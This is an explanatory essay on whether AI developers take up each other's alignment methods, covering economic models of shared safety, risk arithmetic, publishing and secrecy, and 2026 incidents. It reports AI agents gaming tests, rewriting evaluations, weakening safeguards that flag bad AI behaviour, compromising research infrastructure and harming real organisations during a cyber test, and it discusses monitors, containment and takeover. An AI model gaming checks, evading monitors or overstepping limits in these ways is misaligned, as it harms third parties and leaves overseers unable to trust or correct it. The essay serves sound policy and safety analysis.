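# Do AI developers adopt each other's alignment advances?

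## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals and stay within the limits its developers intend. A small number of competing companies train the most capable AI models, and each works on alignment largely by itself. If one company finds a better method, its own models improve, but the effect on other companies' models depends on how much those companies learn about the method and whether they use it. This has become more urgent because AI models now do a good part of AI research, and some of the companies hope these models will work out how to align their successors.

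In an imaginary case, developer A trains a model to write software by trial and reward: the model attempts a task, an automatic test checks the program, and the training process strengthens whatever the model did to earn a pass. But the model can pass without doing the job, by copying the expected answers into its code or rewriting the test so that everything passes. Developer A puts a few hundred copies of its current model to work on this problem, and they find a training method that nearly eliminates the cheating. Developers B and C are several months behind, have the same problem, and have not used the method. By next summer, B will have a model as capable as the one A has today. Will A's discovery have made any difference to that model?

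### Alignment, and why capable models may lack it

An aligned model does what its developer intends, even when nobody is checking. An *alignment advance* is a method, tool or finding that makes models better aligned or shows more reliably whether they are aligned. A's training method would be one, and so would a test that detected the cheating without preventing it.

Developers train a model's goals through examples and rewards rather than writing them out, and they can only reward what they can measure. Weak models rarely find ways to earn the reward without doing what developers intended, but stronger ones find them more often. A stronger model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave better then than at other times, so good test results prove little. People cannot read everything that thousands of fast models write, so developers use other models to monitor them, but the monitors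 may share the faults they are supposed to catch.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has already had trouble of this kind. In July 2026 it discovered that its own agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how AI is speeding up its work, the company shut down its training service and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

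### Research done by AI models

*AI-assisted alignment research* is alignment research in which AI models do much of the work, under human direction. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran an experiment that gives a fair idea of it. The problem was how a weak teacher can train a stronger student, which stands in for people trying to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the share of the "performance gap" that a method recovers:

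share recovered = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the teacher's score, *c* is the score the student could reach at its full capability, and *s* is the student's score after learning from the teacher. If *w* is 60, *c* is 80 and *s* is 70, the student has recovered half the gap.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. The Decoder reported that each copy had its own workspace, a shared forum and access to a server that scored results, and that each started from a deliberately vague suggestion. After 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 97% of the gap at a cost of about $18,000. In the example, the student would score 64.6 with the researchers' result and 79.4 with the copies' result.

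The result is impressive, but the problem was a convenient one. The models were small ones from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, and the agents could get a score for every idea they tried. Much of alignment has no such score, since nobody can yet measure directly whether a model would behave well in a new kind of situation. The Decoder also reported that the gain vanished in production. Later experiments of the same sort had more success with transfer, and one method stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger. Still, a finding that fails to transfer from a company's test models to its own products could also fail to transfer to a competitor's.

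In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave the company's first regular figures on how much of its research AI does. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year, and AI worked alongside people on more than 90% of the research, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), a Reuters story. Claude did not operate with full autonomy in any part of the work.

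OpenAI counts finished tasks instead, and in November it published a sequel to its September account. EconoTimes reported that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so the rise may not be purely a rise in ability. Success also varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

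*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside research organisation METR, used internal data and staff interviews to assess how all this affects the pace of progress. According to Globaia's summary, METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or three would not have surprised it. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, which mostly helps human researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

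### The hope, and the gap in it

These figures give some hope for alignment. A race between companies makes models more capable faster than people can learn to align them, but alignment might keep up if the models can do the research themselves. OpenAI wrote that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher."

The hope depends partly on companies spending the new labour on alignment, and so far they spend most of it on other things. Dunya News reported that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Within the research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September,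 the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. New hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the July incident account for some of that growth, so it is not a reliable measure of what AI labour adds.

It must also be possible to solve alignment with more labour, and to do so in time. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot assume" alignment and safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. The extreme of the trend is *recursive self-improvement*, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. According to The Decoder, Anthropic is "least certain about" whether anyone can solve alignment under those conditions; rare faults might compound from one generation of models to the next. There may be little time to find out. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's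 chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI he compares to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the present trend lasts only another year or two. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a slowdown or pause so that alignment research can catch up.

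Suppose alignment research succeeds at developer A. At first, only A knows the method, and developer B's models keep getting more capable whether or not it ever reaches B. The hope for alignment is usually described as a race between progress in capability and progress in alignment, which overlooks such differences between developers by treating each as a single quantity for the whole world.

B also has AI agents that can do research, so it may well find the method for itself. This is the best reason for optimism about companies that are behind, because research that took A's agents a month might later take B's agents a month too. But B has to assign its agents to the problem, and a company that is behind has strong reasons to assign them to catching up instead. Faster progress also shortens the time available. If METR's central estimate held for B as it does for Anthropic, B would make as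 much progress in six months as it used to make in a year, so the method would have to reach B in half the time to arrive before models of a given capability.

Whether B's failure would matter to anyone but B's customers depends on whether safety is a best-shot good, like a vaccine that only one laboratory needs to find, or a weakest-link good, like a sea wall that protects only as well as its lowest section.

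### Who the runners are

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, three American companies lead: Anthropic with Claude, OpenAI with its GPT models, and Google with Gemini. Meta also competes with them, as does SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's company xAI.

The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and retrain, because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers set during training. Estimates put the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, three to twelve months behind the leading models, depending on the ability measured. Releasing the parameters changes what it means for a developer to adopt an alignment method. OpenAI can correct or withdraw a faulty model that it serves from its own computers,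 but DeepSeek cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a user with modest resources may be able to train the safeguards out.

So B and C in the example could be very different firms. B might be a rich company across town whose staff used to work at A. C might be in another country with different laws, have less computing power, and usually give its models away.

### Four steps from one developer to the next

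*Adoption* means that a developer uses a technique on the models it trains, runs internally or releases. Citing the paper or trying the method on a small test model does not count. Internal models matter because companies use their newest models for their own research before the public sees them, and the incidents at OpenAI happened during internal use.

For B to adopt A's cure for cheating, four things have to happen:

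1. The advance becomes known outside A.
2. B is able to reproduce it.
3. B chooses to use it.
4. B uses it properly.

A failure at any step leaves B's models roughly as they were, and a modest chance of failure at each step makes a large chance of failure overall. If, for illustration, each step has an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one has, B completes all four about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If B and C share the first step and are otherwise independent, both complete all four about 21% of the time. Real odds will vary from case to case, and a rival that finds the method by itself skips the first step.

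Companies have reasons to stop an advance at the first step. When METR finished its assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That evidence concerned the speed of research in general, and keeping it from rivals may even be safer. But secrets about research speed are hard to separate from secrets about alignment methods. A coding model that no longer cheats is a better product, so A's alignment method is also a commercial advantage.

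Knowing that a method exists is not enough to repeat it. B may also need the data that A's agents built, the training software, enough computing power, and a person who has seen the method work. Even with all of these, the method may not help B's model, which B trained differently.

Whether B uses the advance depends largely on how much money, speed or capability it would give up, which people in the field call the *alignment tax*. B may decide that a month's delay is too long while it is behind, or that its customers will not notice the difference.

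Proper use is the easiest step to overlook, because incomplete adoption looks the same as full adoption from outside. B might apply the method to the model it sells but not to the one that writes its research code. Or it might stop as soon as its own tests no longer catch any cheating, even though the model has only learned to cheat in ways the tests miss. Covering only some models can also shift work to the others, even if no one intends to evade a rule. In August OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the computing power lost by Astra-class models. OpenAI interpreted this as researchers finding other uses for the machines. If B applied A's method only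 to its largest model, and the method slowed training, its researchers would have the same reason to move their work to models without it.

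## Whether one safe developer protects everyone

If A's training method never reaches C, or C learns of it and decides not to use it, C's models will go on cheating, and one of them may eventually do something far worse than rewrite a test. Whether A's success still protects the world depends on how the efforts of separate firms combine. Economists have studied that problem for decades, mostly in the context of flood defences and military alliances.

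### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was simply the sum of what people contributed. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the contributions, and *X* is the amount that everyone gets, his three cases are:

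- Summation: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)
- Best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

For contributions of 2, 5 and 9, the sum is 16, the minimum is 2 and the maximum is 9. Adding one unit to either the 2 or the 9 raises the sum, but the minimum rises only if the unit is added to the 2, and the maximum only if it is added to the 9.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer security and illustrates it with a city under attack. If all the work on the city's wall adds to its strength, safety depends on the total work. If the wall varies in height, safety depends on the lowest point, where the attackers come over. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters.

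Discovering A's safety method is a best-shot good, since one firm's discovery is enough to make the knowledge available to everyone in principle. Using the method looks more like a weakest-link good, at least for disasters that a single firm's model could cause alone, such as by helping someone make a pandemic virus. A's discovery doesn't change C's models until C trains them differently.

The three cases also give people different reasons to contribute. With a best-shot good, everyone hopes that someone else will contribute. With a weakest-link good, anyone who contributes less than the others lowers the level for everyone, including themselves. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this on people who contributed in turn. As the theory predicted, free riding was least common with weakest-link goods and most common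 with best-shot goods.

That is mildly encouraging for AI, but in Varian's weakest-link model, each party matches the other's effort only up to the level it would choose if its own effort alone decided the outcome. If A would go up to 10 units and C only up to 3, they can settle at any common level from 0 to 3, and A gains nothing by going above that level. If A moves first and C can see what A has done, they end up at 3. Moving first therefore lets A prevent the worst outcomes, but it can't get C to go past the point where C thinks more safety isn't worth the money. Adding firms makes the problem worse, because one of them is more likely to have a very low limit.

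Real developers also have commercial reasons to work on alignment, so A may well go above 3 whatever C does. The extra effort protects A's customers, but how much it protects anyone else depends on the size of the remaining risks.

### Three developers in one year

Suppose the chance that a firm's AI causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1% for firm A, 5% for firm B and 20% for firm C. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was an early attempt to assess several companies together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from misaligned agents working inside them. Studies of this kind are still far from being able to estimate a yearly probability of catastrophe for each firm.

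If the three risks are independent, the world gets through the year only if it escapes all three:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.752

The total risk is therefore 24.8%. Improving one firm at a time gives very different results.

| Change | A | B | C | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 20% | 24.8% |
| A becomes perfectly safe | 0% | 5% | 20% | 24.0% |
| B becomes as safe as A | 1% | 1% | 20% | 21.6% |
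| C becomes as safe as A | 1% | 5% | 1% | 6.9% |

Giving C the alignment methods A already has lowers the total risk by nearly 18 percentage points, whereas eliminating A's remaining risk lowers it by less than one and might take the hardest research of all.

C contributes most to the total, but A and B also affect it. If safety were strictly a weakest-link good, the total would be C's 20%, and nothing A or B did would matter. Hirshleifer (1985) gave a formula for intermediate cases in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his original paper. The formula ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. Equal weights of 1 give the ordinary sum, while a weight of 1 on the smallest contribution and 0 on the rest gives the weakest link. If the weights fall gradually, the smallest contribution counts most, but the others still count. Cornes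 (2007) calls such goods "weaker-link" in *Weak Links, Good Shots*.

In this example, the total risk is close to the sum of the firms' risks. Cutting C's risk by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.94 points, and cutting A's by one point lowers it by 0.76. C matters much more than A mainly because C's risk can fall by 20 points and A's by only one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an exact sum, in which C accounts for 78% of the danger, B for 18% and A for 4%. A cheap improvement is therefore worth having at any firm, but most of the room for improvement is at the riskiest firm.

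The calculation assumes that the firms fail independently, which is doubtful when they use similar methods and hire one another's staff. If anything that causes a disaster at A also causes one at B, and anything that causes one at B also causes one at C, the total is exactly 20% and safety is a weakest-link good. If no two firms ever fail in the same year, the total is 26%. Correlation can't move the starting figure outside that range, so it makes little difference at first.

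It makes more difference once a method spreads. Suppose C adopts A's method and both firms believe they have reached 1%, but a hidden flaw in the method makes the true figure 10% for each. If the flaw causes both to fail together, the total is 14.5% instead of the 6.9% they expected. If it causes failures separately, the total is about 23%. Either result is better than 24.8%, but A and C would both be relying on the same mistake, and neither would be well placed to notice it.

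The size of each firm also matters. Suppose risk grows with use, as if each unit of use were a separate trial. If A's business grew tenfold and C's shrank to a tenth, A's risk would be 9.6% and C's 2.2%. With B unchanged, the total would be 16.0%, and A would be the largest source of risk even though it was still the most careful firm per unit of use.

A partial improvement at C can also make things worse. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper on how progress in alignment can backfire, describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but still too dangerous for deployment to benefit society. For example, C may have a model that is too unreliable to release. Adopting half of A's method could make that model good enough to sell, which would increase the risk C poses to everyone else.

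### What a safe leader could do for the rest

The example so far leaves out anything A's safe models might do about the models at B and C, which is most of what optimists have in mind when they say it matters who builds powerful AI first.

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares AI development to a race in which a single mine can kill all the runners. A careful company that runs too fast may set off a mine itself, but if it runs too slowly, someone less careful gets ahead. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought this would be nerve-wracking even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, because so many developers might skip the extra work. He hoped that careful developers would always have enough combined power to "contain" the careless ones, by preventing the release of misaligned systems or by preventing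 released ones from causing a catastrophe.

Much of the protection would come from the careful developers' own AI. To get money or computing power, a rogue system will probably have to break into other people's computers, and A's models could find the security holes first and write patches. A's models could also watch for signs of a rogue system, such as copies of a model running on machines that nobody rented for it. Even without anyone hunting for it, a rogue system would have more trouble earning money or finding allies if equally capable safe systems were already doing the same work.

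A could also use its lead to help B and C before their models become dangerous. A's models could continue the alignment research and package the results for firms with less skill. They could also build demonstrations of what goes wrong without the method, which might persuade C's managers even if a paper would not. Unlike the security repairs, this help still needs C's cooperation. The repairs protect even people who have never heard of A, and they are the reason to take the best-shot view of AI safety seriously.

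Companies have begun to do some of this. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, to selected partners who used it to strengthen their defences. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which AI companies share some safety information, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that getting such abilities to defenders first was one of the most effective responses available (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He cited Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as examples. He also described how quickly AI had become better at finding vulnerabilities. In spring 2025, researchers at Berkeley used leading models to find 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, and that summer Google reported that its own agent had found about 20.

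If A's defence blocks 80% of the risk from each rival in the three-developer example, B's risk falls to 1% and C's to 4%. With A's own 1%, the total risk is 5.9%. That is slightly lower than the 6.9% if C adopted A's method, so C's refusal would do little harm.

A's protection could also make C more careless, since free riding is worst with best-shot goods. If C relied on that protection and let its own risk double to 40%, the total risk would be 9.8%, which is worse than 5.9% but still far better than having no defence.

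There is a more general argument that safe AI could compete successfully with unsafe AI. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, considered it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The idea is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size with aligned AI working for them could do too, and gain about as much. The name recalls a proof in game theory in which one player does at least as well as the other by copying the other's strategy. If an unaligned AI would invest, trade, recruit allies and build factories, an aligned AI can do the same for its owners.

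If the assumption is true, safety depends on the share of the world's resources held by people with aligned AI. People who start with 90% should keep roughly 90% of the influence, and a careless firm with 2% could not take over merely because its AI had no ethical constraints. A would not have to be far ahead of everyone else, but careful developers together would need far more resources than careless ones.

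In the comments on Christiano's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai doubted that copying would work so well. He argued that people make mistakes about what they want, and an AI that defers to its user will respect some of those mistakes, while an unaligned AI is not constrained by them and can exploit them. A person may also be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that users would not have to choose the strategy. They could ask for something general, such as influence they can use later for whatever they turn out to want, and let the AI judge which resources would be useful. That answers the objection about understanding better than the one about deference, because the user must still eventually decide what to do with the influence.

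Christiano worried that even after somebody understands alignment, many people may not be trying to use it, and whatever values their systems end up with will gain influence. He also feared that people would give resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. C's customers might do that because C's model was cheaper.

The assumption is narrower than the hope people base on it. It covers competition for influence, in which each side can copy the other's moves, but some catastrophes don't involve such competition. If C's model helps somebody release a virus, A's model gains nothing by releasing another, and the outcome depends on whether the means of defence are as good as the means of attack.

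### Attack may be easier than defence

Varian included a short model of a defender facing an attacker, in which the chance that the system survives depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The outcome depends on each side's ratio of cost per unit of effort to the value of its prize. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker keeps attacking anyway.

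Better AI makes security holes easier to find, repair and exploit. While A's models lead, only defenders benefit, which is the reason to get there first. Once C's models catch up, attackers benefit too. The outcome then depends on how much of the defensive work lasts, because repaired holes stay repaired but new software brings new ones.

AI models have become better at attacking computer networks very quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks for models to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra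 and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, without human help, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

Zero Energy tested attack, so it doesn't show that defenders are losing. The owner of such a network could run the same models against it first and close whatever routes they found. But somebody has to do that for every network that matters. Meserole warned that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government were especially exposed, because they have weak defences and automation makes them worth attacking. A's models can write a repair in an afternoon, but a water company with one IT technician may not install it for a year. So even defence depends on its weakest link, the organisations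 least able to use what A gives them.

Computer security also favours the defender, since copying a repair takes almost no effort. Biology is much less favourable. A's models might design a vaccine quickly, but factories still have to make it and people have to be willing to take it, while the virus spreads by itself. The 80% in the example might be a fair guess for some dangers and far too optimistic for others, and an average over all of them would hide the ones that matter most.

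### Powers no company should have

A can offer its customers safer software without anyone's permission. Other parts of the defence are harder for a private company. If A's models repaired a stranger's computer without permission, they would be breaking into it. A would need to see inside C's data centres to find out whether C is training something dangerous, and it would need the law or some kind of force to stop C.

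Karnofsky thought that if dangerous AI seemed about to appear, governments might have to act drastically on limited information. He compared this with the ways states try to stop one another's nuclear weapons programmes, which range from sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes. In his account, these powers belong to governments, but a government that used A's models to decide which projects were dangerous would be relying on A, whose competitors would be among the developers being judged. Karnofsky also noted that a company could easily persuade itself that its own systems were safer than everyone else's and that it should therefore press ahead.

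Better alignment does not help with this, and in one respect it makes the problem worse, because the better A's method works, the more completely A's models serve A. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* uses the term "bad principal problem" for the risk that an AI system may be aligned with somebody whose aims are harmful. If A's models could contain every rival, they could also do much else, and the people they protected would have little besides A's good intentions to keep them safe from A. The more detailed post that Karnofsky condensed into his essay assumes a well-meaning company and a well-meaning international agency that trust each other, a setup he called "relatively rosy".

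Governments have already begun to limit access to such models. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the government also put export controls on Mythos and a related, more restricted model, Fable, for 18 days. Both steps restrain the companies, but they also mean that a leading developer may not be free to defend everyone even if it wants to. An export rule could keep a hospital in another country from getting the repairs just when it needs them.

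A can do much of the useful work without special powers. It can publish repairs, warn other firms about dangerous behaviour and sell monitoring to anyone who wants it. If these voluntary measures blocked half of the rivals' risk, the total in the example would fall from 24.8% to 13.1%. That would be a large reduction, but C would still be the main danger, and A would have no right to do anything more about it.

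### How long a leader has

The defence also takes time to build. In the post behind his essay, Karnofsky gave his imaginary leading company between six months and two years before anyone else was likely to deploy a comparable system. In that time, the company had to make its own AI safe and then start using it to protect others.

Measured leads are near the bottom of that range or below it. Meserole testified, according to Just Security, that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to between four and six. He attributed part of the loss to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. AISI found a similar trend when it compared open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six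 to ten months through most of 2025. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. It uses a different index from AISI's, so its figure doesn't show that the gap has begun to widen.

These figures measure how long foreign or open-weight developers take to catch up with the leading group, but A needs to know its lead over B, its rival in the same city, which may be much shorter. Just Security pointed out that when several American companies are developing comparable models, a Chinese laboratory needs access to only one of them. A leader that limits its own release to trusted defenders therefore gains little time unless the others do the same.

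Release dates make the leading developer's lead look shorter than it is. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was unreleased. A developer that trusts such a model enough to use it can begin defensive work with it months before any public release.

If AI doubles the pace of research, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a five-month lead allows about ten months' worth of research at the old pace. A's models might well finish their share of the defence in that time, but the hospitals and water companies would still have only five months to install the results, and so would a legislature that had to authorise anything. In the example, a defence that blocks 80% of the rivals' risk but comes into service halfway through the year leaves a total risk of 15.9%, most of it from the six months before the defence is in service.

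### Whether the leader's own models are safe

The argument for a protective leader assumes that A's risk is very low. A also has to know that it is low, because the defence would consist of highly capable models looking for weaknesses in real computer systems, and in 2026 models went wrong while doing something very similar.

AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a standard exercise, retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had already disclosed three other cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems after a mistake in setting up an outside test environment gave them internet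 access.

The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking because the testers wanted to see their full ability. Ordinary customers would have met more resistance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still identified two alignment problems as well as a failure of operational security. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and the company had described both in earlier reports on its models. A model that will harm strangers to finish an exercise is poorly suited to guarding their networks, even if it is good at finding vulnerabilities.

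Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argued that known misalignment would probably do little harm and that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. The limitations it listed included the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.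 The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto its publication, but the company removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If the risk is low because models have limited abilities, it will not stay low by itself as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had much more access to the company's data, again found in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time the risk from automating AI research. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

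This is a problem for the best-shot case. If A's true risk is 10% rather than 1%, a defence that blocks 80% of its rivals' risk leaves the total risk at 14.5% instead of 5.9%, and A becomes the largest source of that risk. To contain everyone else's AI, A would also need models far more capable than the ones METR reviewed. METR's main reason for thinking those models safe would no longer apply, and A would need to have found a better one by then.

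## Publishing, withholding and copying safety research

A leading developer may not be able to protect everyone from careless rivals, so it matters a great deal whether B and C use A's fix for cheating in their own models. Developers usually share research as a paper, which anyone can read within hours of its release. But a paper only describes an advance, and it leaves out several things B needs to use it.

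### What a paper contains

Suppose developer A trains a model to write programs and uses a second model, the monitor, to read each one. A program that passes the automatic test earns its reward only if the monitor finds no cheating. The developer trained the monitor on thousands of programs that its staff and agents had labeled honest or dishonest. It also spent a long time finding out how strict the monitor should be, because a monitor that is too strict denies rewards to honest programs that merely look odd, and one that is too lax trains the model to hide its cheating.

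| Part of the advance | In the example | What a typical paper gives B |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Withhold the reward when a monitor finds cheating | All of it |
| Recipe | How strict to make the monitor and when to switch it on | The main settings, but few of the failed ones |
| Code | Software connecting the monitor to A's training system | Sometimes a simplified version |
| Data | Thousands of programs sorted into honest and dishonest | A few examples |
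| Trained monitoring model | The monitor itself | Nothing, unless A releases it separately |
| Computing power | Enough to check every program during training | At best, a figure for how much A used |
| Staff know-how | Noticing when the model has begun to hide its cheating | Very little |

The idea alone is useful, because once B knows that the approach works, it can stop spending time on approaches that don't, and a capable team may be able to rebuild the rest. The trained monitor would save B much more time, since B could just run it, but A has reasons not to release it. If A built the monitor from one of its commercial models, releasing it would give away part of the product. Anyone could also train a model against a released monitor until the model could fool it. And the monitor might help B less than it helps A, because it learned from the ways A's model cheats, and B's model may cheat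 in other ways.

Know-how spreads between developers mostly through people. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post about what companies leave unpublished, quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The post says this might help laboratories in the same area but probably wouldn't reach China. One developer may therefore learn how a method works from a former colleague of the person who built it, while another has only the paper.

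### Who would do the work at B

A firm with no alignment researchers can't do much with alignment research. B's staff have to notice the paper among hundreds of others, judge whether the result is real and find out whether B's own models have the same fault. They then have to rebuild the missing parts of the method and recognise when their version is going wrong. Economists call the ability to use outside research *absorptive capacity*, and firms acquire it largely by doing their own research. This limits free riding, because B avoids the cost of discovering A's method but still has to employ researchers capable of similar work. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists this as a possible benefit of secrecy, because a company that has to build its own safety team may understand the methods better and apply them more carefully.

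AI agents could do much of the work of porting a published method, which is usually better defined than discovering one and so suits agents better. They can write the missing code overnight and try fifty settings where B's staff would try five. But OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so B would need people to check the results. Agents also do best when their work is scored, and the obvious score here is how often B's tests detect the model cheating. A model that cheats only in situations the tests don't cover would score as well as an honest one.

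B would also be giving a programming task to agents that are copies of a model that cheats on programming tasks. They might alter the evaluation, leave the model unchanged and report success. B could have people inspect samples of the work, or pay to use A's better-behaved model instead, if A's terms allow that. C may not have the second option. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

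### When the discoverer is an unreleased model

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap, and Anthropic also sold access to that model to the public. An outside group could use the same model, build a similar scoring server and repeat the experiment for about the original $18,000. Outside groups can't do this when an unreleased model did the research, and Anthropic's most capable model was unreleased in mid-July 2026.

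B would then have the paper and weaker agents, and might find that nobody at A could answer its questions. If A's agents ran ten thousand experiments and kept whatever worked, A's staff may know that the monitor should switch on a tenth of the way through training, but not why. That would make the setting a poor guide for training a different model.

Agents can log every failed attempt, which gives them one advantage over human researchers here. B would learn far more from a complete log than from a paper. But rivals would also learn what A's unreleased model can do and how A trains it. Anthropic removed similar evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

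The method may depend on A's unreleased model. If only that model is good enough to serve as the monitor, B can't use the method until it has a comparable one. B will need the method most at about that time, so the delay is less of a problem. But B's monitor would then be a copy of the model it was monitoring, with the same inclination to cheat.

### Why a company might publish

Researchers like other people to read their work, so a company that lets them publish can hire better researchers. Publishing also builds the company's reputation for taking safety seriously, and outsiders who test a published method may find its flaws before those flaws cause harm.

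AI companies also share a reputation. If one company's model fails to fix a bug, the customer tries another company's, but a customer who is blackmailed by a model may give up on such products altogether, because serious misbehaviour is too rare for any company to demonstrate that its own model is safer. If this is right, a company loses little by telling a competitor how to prevent blackmail, and it gains some protection against an accident at that competitor.

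*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the best-known precedent, nuclear power, to AI. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other". They set up an industry body that, with federal regulators as a check, substantially raised safety standards at every plant.

The nuclear industry's shared reputation gave companies a reason to fix their faults, but also a reason to keep them quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

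### Why a company might keep its results

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for a decision to hold back important safety research for commercial reasons. The simplest such reason is that safety helps sell models. If a developer publishes a way to stop its model from cheating, it loses its advantage once a competitor uses the method to stop its own model from cheating.

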